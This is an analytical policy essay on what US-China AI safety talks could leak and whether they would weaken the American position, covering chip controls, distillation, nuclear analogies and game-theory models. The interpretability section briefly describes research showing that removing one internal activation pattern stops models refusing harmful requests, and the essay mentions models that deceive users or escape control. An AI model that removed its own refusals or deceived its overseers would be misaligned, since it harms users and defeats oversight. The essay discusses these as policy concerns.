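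In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves the model's capabilities. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. When the details are too risky to discuss, he would move the conversation to broader approaches to testing.

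The principle is sensible but hard to apply. There is no agreed way to measure either percentage, and a laboratory may have to try a technique to learn how much it improves performance. The kind of ability also matters, because a 2% improvement that is harmless in answering customers' questions might be harmful in designing pathogens.

### The 2025 ranking of topics

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to separate safer topics from riskier ones. The 22 researchers, who worked at universities and institutes in North America and Europe, considered four ways cooperation could go wrong. It could push the most advanced AI further for everyone, or help a rival catch up. It could also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure, or let a participant do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

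They then rated four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as shared definitions and best practices | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
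| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because writing them mostly means putting what both sides already know into a common form. Even so, the researchers warn that governments and companies sometimes use standards to advance their own interests. Shared infrastructure is least suited because a computer cluster bought for safety experiments can also train other models.

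The researchers call the ratings preliminary and did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. The ratings are judgments, not counts of past leaks, and they cover very broad areas. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased answers and tests for help with nerve agents, and the researchers say the risk depends on which one is under discussion. None of the researchers gave a Chinese affiliation, so the paper is a weaker guide to what Chinese institutions would be afraid to reveal. It appeared in April 2025, a year before Mythos, and knowledge of how to test a model's hacking ability has probably become more sensitive since.

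Later work has built on the ranking more than it has tested it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, cites the paper and lists "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations" as areas of mutual benefit. Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations more difficult, but the two positions are compatible. The 2025 paper did not advise against cooperating on evaluations, and the word "certain" allows the dangerous ones to be excluded.

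### Incident reports and evaluation methods

Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss accidents that companies keep quiet. A meeting could lead the two governments to agree on a definition of an incident and, later, to share information about accidents that never became public. A useful alert has to describe what an AI system did, what it affected and whether a government ordered it, but it does not have to include the model's full activity log or explain how the company noticed the problem.

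The most sensitive item in such an alert would be an unfixed software flaw that the AI had exploited. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials have reason to fear that state hackers could see what the government receives. Washington could send the alert at once and hold back the technical description until a fix was ready. That delay would leave Chinese victims exposed for longer, and they might include banks that do business with American ones.

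China already knows more about evaluation methods than critics of the talks assume. American companies publish summaries of their tests, and the British government's AI testing institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his company's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also cites research that found the laboratory's methods converging with American and British ones, but adds that Chinese developers in general have not yet adopted such tests systematically.

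A meeting could therefore help most with organization, such as how to run a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so the developer can fix weaknesses before release. Singer supports sharing that but would withhold the prompts developers use to make models disclose sensitive data. The same caution should apply to any unpublished elicitation technique, because it could improve a Chinese model as soon as someone tried it.

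### Safeguards against CBRN weapons

Much is already public about how developers try to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse, and run separate programs that block suspicious requests. Officials could compare how well these safeguards work and decide at what point a model needs them. They could also discuss physical security at biological laboratories, which Singer says will need to improve worldwide.

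Safety talks have to exclude the test material itself. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, specialists write questions about the hardest steps and record the correct answers, which together could amount to a partial manual. Singer would also withhold specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. Both governments already employ weapons experts, so the greater danger may be that a shared document later reaches someone else. Each side could instead report whether a model gave meaningful help without revealing the questions, though the other side would have to take the result largely on trust.

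### Protection of model weights

Bessent's stated aim for the talks is to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. That depends on protecting the models' weights, or trained parameters, because anyone who copies them has the model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so protecting weights matters mainly for the models that Chinese companies keep private and for the leading American ones.

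General standards for protecting model weights can be public. Bucknall and colleagues compare them to international encryption standards, which countries wrote together while each kept its own equipment secret. Participants in a meeting could also agree on how much protection a dangerous model requires. But American companies have to treat Chinese state hackers as likely thieves, so sharing details of the companies' networks, alarms or known weaknesses would give them to a possible attacker. Since only fairly general material is safe to share, engineers would have little to discuss in depth.

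### Interpretability and verification tools

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, might reveal that a model was deceiving its users even when its answers looked honest. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability. Researchers in both countries publish on it, and anyone can practice on open-weight models, so participants in a meeting would mostly learn which published methods still work on the largest systems.

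The knowledge can also be used for harm. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and that removing it made the models answer harmful requests. That result is public and helps defenders as much as attackers. American companies have more reason to withhold what they learn from their own unreleased models, because a detailed description of a model's internals could reveal how they built it.

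Verification tools could show how much compute a country had used to train a model. Many of the ideas behind them are already in published papers. The two countries would gain most from developing the tools together, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone. The risks are that inspectors in a data center would learn about its hardware and security, or that one side would hide a flaw in the tool that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. AI inspections could similarly limit what visitors see.

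### How technology reaches China without talks

Knowledge passes between the two countries most openly through published research. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. Knowledge flows in both directions. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced deep residual networks, a way of training much larger neural networks that the whole field soon used.

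Chips give China computing power, which talks cannot. China buys some legally and gets others through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

Espionage can deliver the kind of detail that a careful delegation would withhold. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He had worked at Google for years and had access to the files, unlike a visitor at a two-day meeting.

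These routes reduce the value of most things a delegate might accidentally reveal, and canceling a meeting would not close any of them. They do not prove that talks are safe, and a critic can fairly reply that existing leaks are no reason to add another.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Distillation is the route that has most angered Washington. The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8, twelve days before the AI talks in New York. The three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024.

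According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions by sending requests through a gray market of middlemen known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. Some requests were meant to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it.

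Beijing rejected the advisory within a day or so. Its foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, said distillation was a common and neutral practice that American companies used too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's defense partly answers a different charge, since the agencies had also called distillation a legitimate technique and objected to evading restrictions and breaking the American companies' terms of use.

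How much distillation matters is uncertain. The agencies called it the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, and Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither disclosure measures distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The agencies also list GPT-5 and four Claude models among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of those five, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to build the original version. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. Even if they made a mistake, their list includes older models that DeepSeek could have used. But the discrepancy is a reason to want more evidence before accepting that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work.

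Even if distillation is as important as the agencies say, it is done through customer accounts and needs no contact between governments. The agencies propose that American companies detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. American officials could even use talks to complain about distillation. George Chen, of the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that later meetings might take up the subject once the two sides had built some trust.

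### Nuclear safety with Moscow and Beijing

Supporters of cooperation often cite permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

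*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union and Russia to failed efforts with China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes Ding's finding that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. By that standard, a form for reporting AI incidents would be relatively easy to share, like the early permissive action links that locked nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. A full set of tests for whether AI can help make biological weapons would be harder to share.

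Nuclear cooperation with China also began with a large gap in knowledge. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as the leader in every part of the field. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear materials from theft, until accusations of Chinese espionage ended the program.

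A House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, made the best-known accusations in a report released in May 1999. The Cox Report said China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads and had used contacts between scientists to draw out secrets. Scholars at Stanford University criticized it that December for factual errors and alarmist language. US intelligence agencies had concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained secrets by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But they could not separate the contribution of spying from that of published material, scientific contacts and China's own research, so the role of scientific exchanges remained unproven.

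The Cox Report also describes a case that more closely resembles sharing AI incident reports. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. A review committee led by Loral investigated and gave its findings to Chinese engineers without a US export license. The Cox committee said this had helped China make its rockets more reliable and might help its missiles. Loral later paid a $14 million civil penalty. The investigators wanted to prevent another accident. An American engineer who helped a Chinese laboratory find out why its AI agent had gone wrong could have the same aim and still teach the laboratory to build a better agent.

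Critics can also point to civilian nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology, through legal trade and other means. But buying reactor technology transfers much more than discussing how to run a reactor safely. The same essay says Chinese regulators have not kept up with the industry's expansion, which is an argument for helping them.

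Some nuclear security work with China later resumed. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how a Stanford center worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects including defense against nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. Official contact has since broken down, according to NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, but experts from both countries met at the center again in July 2026.

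### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Congress has imposed a near-total ban on cooperation with China in space. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically allows it or NASA certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

China made rapid progress in space anyway. In 2019 it became the first country to land a spacecraft on the far side of the Moon, and in 2022 it finished its own space station. This record weakens any claim that refusing to cooperate is enough to keep China behind. It does not prove that the ban failed, though supporters of engagement conclude that it did. The ban was meant to stop American technology from reaching China, and it may have done so even though China succeeded. China might also have advanced faster with NASA's help.

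The ban also allowed narrow safety work. In early 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency to keep their spacecraft at Mars from colliding. Each side could learn where the other's spacecraft would be without learning how it was built. Good AI incident reports would likewise share the necessary safety information without explaining how the AI system was built.

### Which topics carry real leakage risk

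Talks would carry the most risk if they revealed questions and answers from CBRN tests, unpublished elicitation techniques, the defenses around American model weights or unpatched software flaws. Joint testing that gave Chinese staff access to an unreleased American model would combine several of these risks. Sharing findings about the internals of private models or the design of verification hardware is riskier than it first appears, but engineers could discuss published work on both. Agreeing on definitions of an incident, contact points and general testing standards would reveal very little.

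The risk of giving China technology depends on the format of cooperation as well as its subject. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work together on a shared task, from coordination, in which they pursue a common goal separately. Sheehan's plan, which he calls "AI safety in parallel," is a form of coordination in which each country would improve its own safeguards while exchanging limited information about threats and tests. Chinese and American engineers would not need access to each other's systems.

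Singer recommends that US officials work closely with frontier developers to avoid accidentally giving away company or government secrets. Officials may not recognize a valuable training method, but the company that invented it will. Companies have their own interests, though, and might call ordinary safety knowledge a trade secret or try to steer the talks toward rules that suit them. A government testing body with its own engineers could check their advice.

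The United States could also borrow the certification rule from the Wolf Amendment and have specialists approve written material before each meeting. Delegates would need instructions to keep to the approved material, even in informal conversation. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can run a test on a model while keeping the test questions private. This might eventually let one country test the other's model without either revealing its secrets, though governments would first have to trust the environment.

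Chinese officials have reason to want similar limits. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, is one of the former officials who value the talks for what Americans can learn. In remarks that Chow reported, she suggested that without the talks Americans could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official who read that would probably tell delegates to say less. Stricter limits on both sides reduce what either can leak, but they also make a Chinese laboratory less likely to learn about a dangerous weakness it has not found itself.

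## Would talks weaken the American position in the AI race?

Talks could weaken the American position even if no delegate revealed a secret. Washington might loosen chip controls in return for a safety promise, or hold back a new restriction to avoid spoiling a summit. Beijing might gain prestige from negotiating as an equal. Discussion of shared danger might also build support in America for a slowdown that China did not join. The events of 2026 support some of these worries much better than others, though critics often describe them all as a single loss of leverage.

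### How large the lead is

The American lead is much shorter in models than in computing power. In May 2026, Commerce Department analysts estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, which is still the most specific official figure. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress how fast Chinese companies were catching up.

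The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia, would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast compares the two companies, and the gap between the countries may differ because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a looser estimate that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

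An eight-month gap in models looks small beside a tenfold gap in compute. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese laboratories smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centers and distilling American models. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas and another 7% from smuggling. If those figures are about right, Washington could try to cut off more than a third of China's expected supply without restricting chip production in China.

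Forecasts differ on how long the advantage will last. Harding cites analysts who estimated that the United States had 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that was no longer short of compute. Bessent said on November 20 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. Both could be right, since China might make enough chips for its own developers but still far fewer than Nvidia. In either case, a concession on chips would hurt the United States more than any other.

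### Chips for promises

The structure of the talks makes linkage easy. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI was on the same agenda as trade, rare earths and other economic issues in New York in September 2026, and that officials kept that agenda flexible. A negotiator stuck on tariffs can offer something on AI, or the reverse. Bessent also said he wanted to avoid a "bifurcation of our two systems". He may have meant technical standards, but a critic could take it as a hint that the controls were open to negotiation.

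Washington has bargained with technology controls before. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The truce suspended a package of Chinese controls on rare earths and the American Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). But China was offering minerals, not promises about safety, and the presidents did not agree to an AI dialogue until more than six months later. Threatening to withhold gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, gives Beijing far more leverage than offering to discuss AI accidents, because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

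The history of the H200 chip also counts against the idea that Washington made concessions to get safety talks. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would allow sales to China in exchange for a 25% tariff. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe heavy lobbying by Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent and discourage it from developing its own. Washington reportedly cleared about ten Chinese buyers in the month of the Beijing summit, so goodwill may have played some part. If this was a concession, Beijing hardly used it. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, which suggests that Xi's request in September for looser controls had produced no change.

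In November Washington tightened the controls. On the 16th, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at China's indirect access to American chips. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
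- Exporters also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- Factories that make or package chips for designers without American approval have fewer ways to show that the chips fall outside the controls.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users. The timing suggests that the administration was not holding back on chip restrictions to protect its AI dialogue with China.

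China's Commerce Ministry said the US chip restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the Shenzhen meeting, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). On November 24 Beijing also extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States. Zhao Minghao, a specialist on America at Fudan University, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

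This is only one episode, and it was unusual because the rule followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, both of which strengthened the hawks in Washington. Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that to stop the controls from escalating, Xi's team needs to "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before the Miami summit in December. The two governments could still trade chips for promises there.

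Many supporters of talks would oppose such a trade as firmly as Harding does. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that the talks must stay separate from the rest of the economic contest and that nobody should trade chip access for promises about shared dangers. The two sides differ mainly on whether this administration can keep the subjects separate when the same officials handle both.

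### Restrictions held back for a summit

There is better evidence that Washington delays restrictions to keep relations calm. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Caputo and Curi's six senior sources said that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on November 5. Each time, they said, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. Lutnick said at the November meeting that a crackdown "will start a trade war with China". Trump later suggested that Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" in the relationship.

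The Commerce Department denied part of this account. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice had since taken the lead in a criminal case. The timing is also weak evidence of a link to the summits. With four planned between May and December, almost any decision in that period would fall near one.

Lutnick was reportedly worried about trade, and nothing in the account suggests he was protecting the AI dialogue. Bessent leads that dialogue for the United States, so he had the most obvious reason to go easy on China to protect the talks, yet he was the official who pressed Lutnick hardest to act.

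Taiwan is a second example. The White House held up an arms package worth about $14 billion through the summer, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The delay fits Beijing's aims at the May summit. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Beijing was trying to buy time, forestall new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to rein in Taiwan. Beijing seems to have had some success, but through the summits as a whole. Canceling the AI dialogue would leave the trade talks, the summits and the temptation to delay in place.

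Washington also acted against China shortly before summits, and the summits still took place. The two governments imposed trade curbs on each other in early August. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties* (2026) thought only a major action, or a breach of the other side's core interests, could stop the September meeting. Xi still came about two weeks after the advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. American officials who postpone restrictions for fear of losing a summit may be overestimating the risk.

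### Prestige

Xi does gain standing from being seen with Trump. In November he met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng reports that the summit let Beijing show it could sustain its engagement with Washington while hosting the region's leaders. Stable relations also help Xi at home, where he is expected to win a fourth term at a Party congress in 2027.

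A meeting of specialists on model testing offers very little of this. The incident channel would be even less visible, since neither government would want to advertise its use. Beijing might cite the dialogue as proof that it is an equal partner in governing AI, which could help it recruit countries to its World AI Cooperation Organization. An American refusal to talk would also help it recruit, by letting it say that Washington was the obstacle. Nobody has a convincing way to measure whether talking or refusing would help Beijing more, but the difference is probably small.

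### Pressure to slow down at home

Some supporters do hope that the dialogue will lead to a slowdown. Six days before the New York meeting, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published a proposal titled *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A skeptic who suspects that "exchanging views" is only a first step is therefore right about some supporters.

But most of the pressure to slow down in 2026 came from American companies, and it began before the talks. Anthropic said in June that slowing development "would likely be a good thing", and in early September OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until companies had agreed on safety standards. The administration flatly rejected such calls, citing the race with China, the same month Bessent met He Lifeng. It evidently thought it could hold talks while refusing a slowdown.

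How much the American position would weaken depends on what the companies have to do. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have asked for would change America's position in the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. His estimate leaves out a pause, which most advocates of a pause want only if China joins. It also looks too low for some recent proposals. In November 2026 Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If all American progress stopped during that wait and China kept going, the wait would use up a quarter to three-eighths of an eight-month lead. The real loss would be smaller because other work would continue, but several such waits could still add up to a significant loss.

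### Amodei's case for a lead and a deal

Amodei wants to keep China behind in AI and to reach an understanding with it. He thinks very capable AI would give a country so much military and political power that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He also thinks AI could escape everyone's control, whoever builds it. In his view, racing at full speed makes that more likely, but if the United States stopped alone, China would take the lead. He proposes that the United States widen its lead, use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously, and negotiate limits that China would accept.

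That is why Amodei used his September essay to ask companies to slow down and to ask Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to overseas data centers. The November rule now restricts that access. He already supported chip controls in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's first big success that the company had joined three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that this made export controls even more important. Anthropic, in a policy paper with scenarios for 2028, likewise urges democracies not to squander their lead in compute.

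The call to slow down is newer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for American law in Amodei's November essay. They include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Critics who want less rivalry question the premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume Americans could still control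 it. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting the AI cold war he says he wants to avoid.

Hawks reply that a lead is worth having only if the country that holds it keeps advancing. If America has two or three years before China solves its compute shortage, a slowdown would give up an advantage it cannot regain. Some commercial critics object to the other half of Amodei's plan, the refusal to sell chips to China. If Huang is right about dependence, that refusal speeds up the Chinese industry that Amodei fears.

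Both groups could question whether the parts of his argument are consistent, because a lead large enough to make slowing down safe may also be large enough to make Beijing refuse a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. His solution is to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual limit. This linkage runs in the opposite direction from the one Harding fears. It might work, but it would tie AI safety to the trade dispute even more tightly than the New York agenda did.

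### Two games

Two simple games help explain why people who agree on these facts can still disagree about talks. In each game, two countries choose at the same time whether to be careful or to race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one country, and the game is the same from the other country's side.

| Outcome for one country | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 3 |
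| It races while the rival is careful | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It is careful while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. In the assurance game, being careful earns 4 if the rival is careful and nothing if not, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing earns 3 if the rival is careful and 1 if not, so it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Being careful is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If Washington thought there was a 40% chance that Beijing would be careful, being careful would be worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. Evidence that raised the chance to 60% would make being careful worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. Reassurance could therefore change what each country does, even without a treaty.

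In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival is careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is always better by 1, even if the rival is certain to be careful, so reassurance doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 on any country that raced would be enough, and Salib's threat to throttle trade is an attempt to create one.

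Promises are of limited use in the assurance game as well. A country that intends to race still wants its rival to be careful, because its own payoff is then 3 instead of 1. A country would therefore promise caution whether or not it meant it. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about games with this structure in 1990. To raise *p*, a country needs to offer evidence that would be hard to fake, such as published test results or a delayed release.

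The evidence about China is mixed. Thorbecke cites findings by Concordia AI that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year. Beijing has to make its own estimate about America, and it can see that American companies publish more about safety but that the White House has refused to slow down.

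An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether racing alone is better for a country than both sides being careful. Someone who thinks a reckless developer would probably lose control of its own system, and suffer along with everyone else, should see an assurance game, while someone who thinks the risk is manageable and the prize enormous will see a prisoner's dilemma. Part of the disagreement about diplomacy is therefore about the risks and rewards of AI. Bessent's statement that keeping the technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models suggests the second view, while Amodei's warnings about loss of control suggest the first.

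Bauschard's objection concerns a different number, the 0 for being careful alone. If falling behind China for a while would be bad but not disastrous, that outcome might be worth 0.5. Being careful would then be the better choice in the assurance game whenever *p* was above one third, so Washington would need less reassurance. Racing would still be the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

Both games assume that the two countries want the same things. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are racing to build AI that can do nearly everything a person can do on a computer, while China is running several races, and keeping up with the best American models is only one of them. If that is right, Beijing might gain less from racing alone than Washington assumes. The games also treat a single choice as final, whereas real governments can watch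 each other and respond.

### Whether it helps to know more

Former officials such as Jeannette Chu value the talks because they could help Washington learn about Chinese AI. Chow quotes her as saying that the talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures.

A well-known model suggests that such knowledge can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. For each team, a disaster is worth 0,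 its own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so with full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster.

Surprisingly, the danger in the model tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The effect is clearest with two teams and full enmity. The table gives the average chance of disaster in that case, calculated from the model's rules, when capability ranges from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 4.

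| What the teams know | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 23% |

When both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is full, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, because any more caution would let its rival overtake it. If it is ahead by 0.9, the risk is 10%. Knowing the rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, and it can make a leader with a large advantage more careful.

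This gives Amodei's strategy some support, since a larger lead allows more safety. But in the two-team case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so hostility matters too. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, give a safety level of 0.4. If chip controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 0.9, safety would fall to about 0.33. Talks that lowered hostility a little could make up for some loss of lead, though nobody knows how to measure either.

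The model does not settle whether to talk. Each government already knows its own country's systems fairly well and can test many of the other's, because companies release them. Complete ignorance, the safest row in the table, is therefore no longer possible. The teams in the model also learn only about capability, never about how careful their rival is. Safety talks are supposed to reveal how careful each side is, which is what matters in the assurance game. Sheehan argues that without such information each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race.

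Better knowledge of China's progress could also correct a mistaken fear. Many Americans believe China is ahead in AI, and politicians who share that belief may reject precautions that the actual American lead leaves time for. But if an American delegation discovered an unreleased Chinese model almost as good as America's own, it would probably come home asking for faster development.

Chinese delegates will say little about failures if they expect American officials to exploit what they hear, and failures are the most useful thing either side could report. American negotiators could reduce this problem by asking about safeguards and accidents and leaving estimates of Chinese capability to the intelligence agencies, which will produce them whether or not the talks happen.

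## Would a formal agreement bind only the side that keeps it?

A delegation can control what it says at a meeting, but a formal agreement would restrict what American companies or armed forces did afterward, and China might break it while the United States kept it. The R Street Institute opposes signing anything because of this danger. It argues that useful talks can drift into binding commitments, and that a commitment nobody can easily check favors the party willing to cheat. That party may leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners are still planning around the old limits, or it may stay in and cheat secretly.

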